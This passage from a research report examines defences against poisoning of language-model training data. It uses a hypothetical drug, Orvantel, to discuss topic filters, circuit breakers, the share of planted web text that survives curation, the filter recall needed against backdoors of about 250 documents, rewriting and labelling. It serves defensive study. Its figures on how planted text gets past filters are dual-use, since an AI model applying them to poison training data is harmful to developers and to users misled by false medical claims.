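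The researchers then tried to fine-tune the missing knowledge into the filtered models using the relevant papers. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful text. It quickly stopped working even after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no such effect on the filtered models. This is strong evidence that the filtered models really lacked the knowledge, like the fresh network's slow relearning of Korean in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

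The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. They answered well when the researchers asked 1,000 questions about papers and supplied the relevant abstract with each one. This is a weakness of filtering out dangerous knowledge, but it is partly helpful for medical errors. A model that never learned a false claim about Orvantel could still answer from the correct drug label, though it could equally repeat a false claim from a web page.

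### Why a topic filter can't find a false claim

The biology filter removed text that was mostly true. It worked because the subject has its own vocabulary and the developers were willing to remove the whole subject from the training data. The false claim that Orvantel is safe with alcohol uses the same words as the official warning, so a filter based on vocabulary would remove both.

Suppose f false and t true documents discuss a claim. A filter catches a share r of the false ones and wrongly discards a share φ of the true ones. The false share of what remains is

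f(1 − r) / [f(1 − r) + t(1 − φ)]

If the filter can't distinguish true from false, r equals φ and the share stays the same, however much text it removes. In tests, the biology word list caught 98% of the target documents. Its precision and accuracy in the same tests imply that it also flagged 54–69% of the other documents, many of which were ordinary biology papers. A developer could accept such losses when filtering weapons research, but hardly when filtering text about drug safety.

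Comparing claims instead of words would help in principle, but the available checkers are too crude. The knowledge-graph program from New York University wrongly flagged 56% of harmless passages (a calculated figure), so using it on training text could remove more than half of the accurate medical material. Zhang and colleagues expected false comparisons like theirs to get past most filters. The rules in Hu and colleagues' experiments were stated in ordinary prose, so they had no distinctive format for a filter to detect.

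A developer could instead discard all unchecked text on a narrow subject, such as drug doses, and have the model look up answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for sensitive biology, with a database that the model can search only when talking to trusted users. Nobody has tested this for false medical claims. If the search failed, the model would have nothing reliable to fall back on. The method also wouldn't extend to medicine as a whole, because it would discard too much text. The 60 topics in the New York University experiment alone appeared in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents.

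O'Brien and colleagues also tried to protect filtered models further by teaching them false biology. They had a language model rewrite papers to include subtle or glaring errors, then mixed the results into the filtered models' mid-training data. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and training on the false papers often raised scores on the dangerous-biology tests. They suspect that the biology-related text helped the models guess, and that rewriting each paper separately failed to create a coherent set of false beliefs.

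That second explanation agrees with Krestnikov's result that small models favoured the truth over random errors but not over one consistent false rule. If that explanation is right, scattered mistakes on the web do less harm than many documents making the same false claim, and a filter should concentrate on those documents.

### How much planted text survives curation

Developers already clean web text before training, mainly to remove spam, duplicates and badly written pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined how much planted text would get through. They considered one way for outsiders to add text to web pages they don't own, and tested it on saved copies of pages so as not to affect real sites. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

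P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(text is captured) × P(page passes the filters)

In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% were suitable. The program that extracts text from web pages captured the planted passage in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages passed all the filters from Olmo 3's training data pipeline. Multiplying these rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) suggests that a planted passage would survive extraction and filtering on about 0.13% of all pages.

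This is the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents through, allowing for a lower chance than they measured. They also note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's collection, which is 0.067%. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of pages before filtering and the second is a share of documents after filtering.

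The filters removed 94.5% of the captured pages with planted text and 92.8% of similar pages with ordinary contributions from outsiders. Graf and colleagues found that the planted text had no significant effect on whether a page was removed. The filters were rejecting pages for low quality rather than for false claims, and one passage that passed the quality filter claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia.

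The estimate depends on a single set of filters. Real websites may also block automated posts in ways that a saved copy doesn't show, so the true chance may be lower. Commercial developers may use other crawlers and stricter filters, but they publish few details.

Graf and colleagues suggest judging text from outsiders separately from a page's main text, and giving less weight to pages that let anyone add text. Developers could also compare copies of a page from different dates and treat recent additions as riskier. These measures use a passage's origin rather than its content, so they don't require knowing the truth about Orvantel. But they would penalise honest contributors and miss false claims written by a site's owner.

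### How much of the poison a filter must catch

Souly and colleagues' simple backdoor needed somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. If an attacker plants N documents and the model can tolerate T, the filter's recall must be at least

1 − T/N

| Documents planted | Recall to leave 250 | Recall to leave 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.75% | 99.9% |

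Since 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, a filter facing 10,000 must catch more than 97.5% of them. Catching 99% would leave 100, the number at which the backdoor failed. The biology word list, with its 98% recall, would leave 200, which is in the range that Souly and colleagues did not test. That list also had the advantage of targeting a known subject. Requiring a classifier to agree before discarding a document saves good text but can only lower recall.

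Filters that look for poison without knowing its subject face a harder trade-off between removing poison and keeping clean data. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested a filter that discards examples with a high loss, on the assumption that poisoned examples are harder for a model to predict. Removing half of the poison meant discarding 22% of the training set when the filter used a model before fine-tuning, and 53% when it used a model that had trained on the data for six passes. The trained model had already learned the poisoned examples, so their loss was no longer unusually high.

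Later filters do much better on some kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for training sets that pair images with text, caught an average of 98.4% of the poison across 19 attacks and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean examples. For 17 of the attacks, the success rate after filtering was 10% or less. For another, it rose from 93.1% to 94.0%, so high recall doesn't guarantee that an attack fails. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested filters, including a language model given a full description of the attack, and reported that poisoning can survive data-level defences.

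A false fact may not have a threshold like a backdoor's, because its effect probably depends on how much true text contradicts it. Suppose, as a simplification, that the probability of a model giving the false answer equals the share of documents on the subject that are false. To keep that probability below 10%, more than nine true documents must remain for every false one. The table shows what that requires if an attacker plants 10,000 false documents and the filter discards no true ones.

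| True documents on the subject | False documents that may remain | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 10,000 | none |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 900 | 100 | 99% |
| 18 | 2 | 99.98% |

For a common drug, a mediocre filter might be enough, and each false document it removes helps. For a drug like Orvantel, which has only a few reliable pages about it, the filter would have to be better than any described here. Weighting trusted sources more heavily reduces how good the filter has to be, because it has the same effect as adding true documents.

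Graf and colleagues' training experiments suggest that filtering may protect real models less than this calculation implies. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data containing text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured company. In the largest model, a poison rate of 0.1% raised that preference by 19.0 points over a clean model, while 0.001% raised it by 11.2 points. A filter that caught 99% of the poison would have removed only about two-fifths of the effect. In the smallest model, the same reduction in poison cut the effect from 18.6 points to 3.0.

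Clean supervised fine-tuning then reduced the remaining bias in the largest model to between 2.3 and 3.3 points, depending on the poison rate. This is useful evidence that ordinary post-training can greatly weaken a planted preference, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure bias before post-training in their similar comparisons. Fine-tuning also weakened the preference more in larger models, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found in their agents. However, Graf and colleagues tested the base models in the poison's own format and the fine-tuned models in a chat format, which could explain some of the drop. They also ran no relearning test, and their poison consisted of questions and answers rather than articles.

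### Rewriting and labelling unreliable text

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in better prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this also removes poison by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They used four kinds of poison from Zhang and colleagues' work and checked about 300 documents of each kind.

| Planted content | Still present after rewriting |
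|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of the prompt | 1.0% |
| Trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% |
| False or biased comparison | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed almost all of the artificial strings that backdoors depend on, but about two-thirds of the comparisons remained, as expected from a faithful paraphrase. Rewriting might even make a false medical claim harder to detect by turning a careless, anonymous post into encyclopedic prose. A developer could also prompt the rewriting model to correct errors, but the model would need accurate information to do this, and it may have been trained on the same poisoned web data.

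Labelling keeps the text in the training data and tells the model what kind of text it is. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two versions from earlier work on offensive language. One adds a toxicity score to each training text, and the other adds a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. When the model is used, the prompt includes the label for harmless text. On ToxiGen, a test with statements about minority groups, the sentence version lowered the average toxicity of a model's output from 41.4 to 19.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. On prompts designed to provoke toxic continuations, it lowered toxicity only from 31.2 to 30.1.

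For medical text, the label could name the source, such as a drug regulator or an anonymous post, which is often easier to establish than whether the text is true. Labelling would train the model to suppress what it learned from the anonymous posts rather than remove it, so the model could still reproduce it under a different label or no label. None of these experiments labelled medical claims.

### The case for keeping some bad text

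Li and colleagues argued that removing all toxic text can make a model harder to correct. They trained OLMo models with a billion weights on a fixed amount of filtered web text, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0 and 25% of each mixture, and two models were trained on each. The table shows average toxicity on ToxiGen.

| Correction after pre-training | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
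|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic at first, but after every correction it was less toxic than the model trained without it. One correction, steering, shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen pattern as it writes. The benefit with steering was greatest when about 10% of the training data was 4chan text, and shrank at higher percentages. Strong steering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan.

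Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity, and a model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity and some harmless concept overlap by 0.8, moving the model's activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the harmless concept. If they overlap by 0.4, the side effect is half as large. In a tiny network with 12 patterns to store in four dimensions, Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern became less entangled as they added examples of it. In the larger models, they did not measure entanglement directly. They showed that classifiers could identify toxic text from the internal activity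 slightly more accurately after training on 4chan.

Toxic posts share a recognisable tone, so a model can learn toxicity as one concept and a developer can steer the model away from it. A soberly written claim that Orvantel is safe with alcohol has no such tone. Slocum and colleagues' probes mostly classified planted falsehoods as true. This suggests that steering a model towards what it treats as true would not correct planted falsehoods and could reinforce them. In that case, adding more false articles to the training data would only strengthen the claim.

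O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction in response to this work. They suggest that exposure to bad text may help a model control general tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, while filtering works better for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. They support the first claim with tests on another group's models, in which filtering out harmful text did not consistently make the models more resistant to fine-tuning. The distinction fits the available results, but nobody has tested both kinds of content in the same model.

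Medical misinformation can teach a model both tendencies and knowledge. The general habit of giving bad advice, which fine-tuned models pick up from thousands of careless answers, behaves like a tendency, and researchers have weakened it by adjusting a single internal pattern. Including some quackery in the pre-training data might make that pattern clearer and easier to control. A specific false claim about one drug is knowledge, and the better case there is for keeping text that refutes it. After Nature exposed bixonimania, a filter that discarded every page containing the word would have removed both the hoax and the explanations of it. A model trained on the remaining pages might still accept the disease as real when a user named it.
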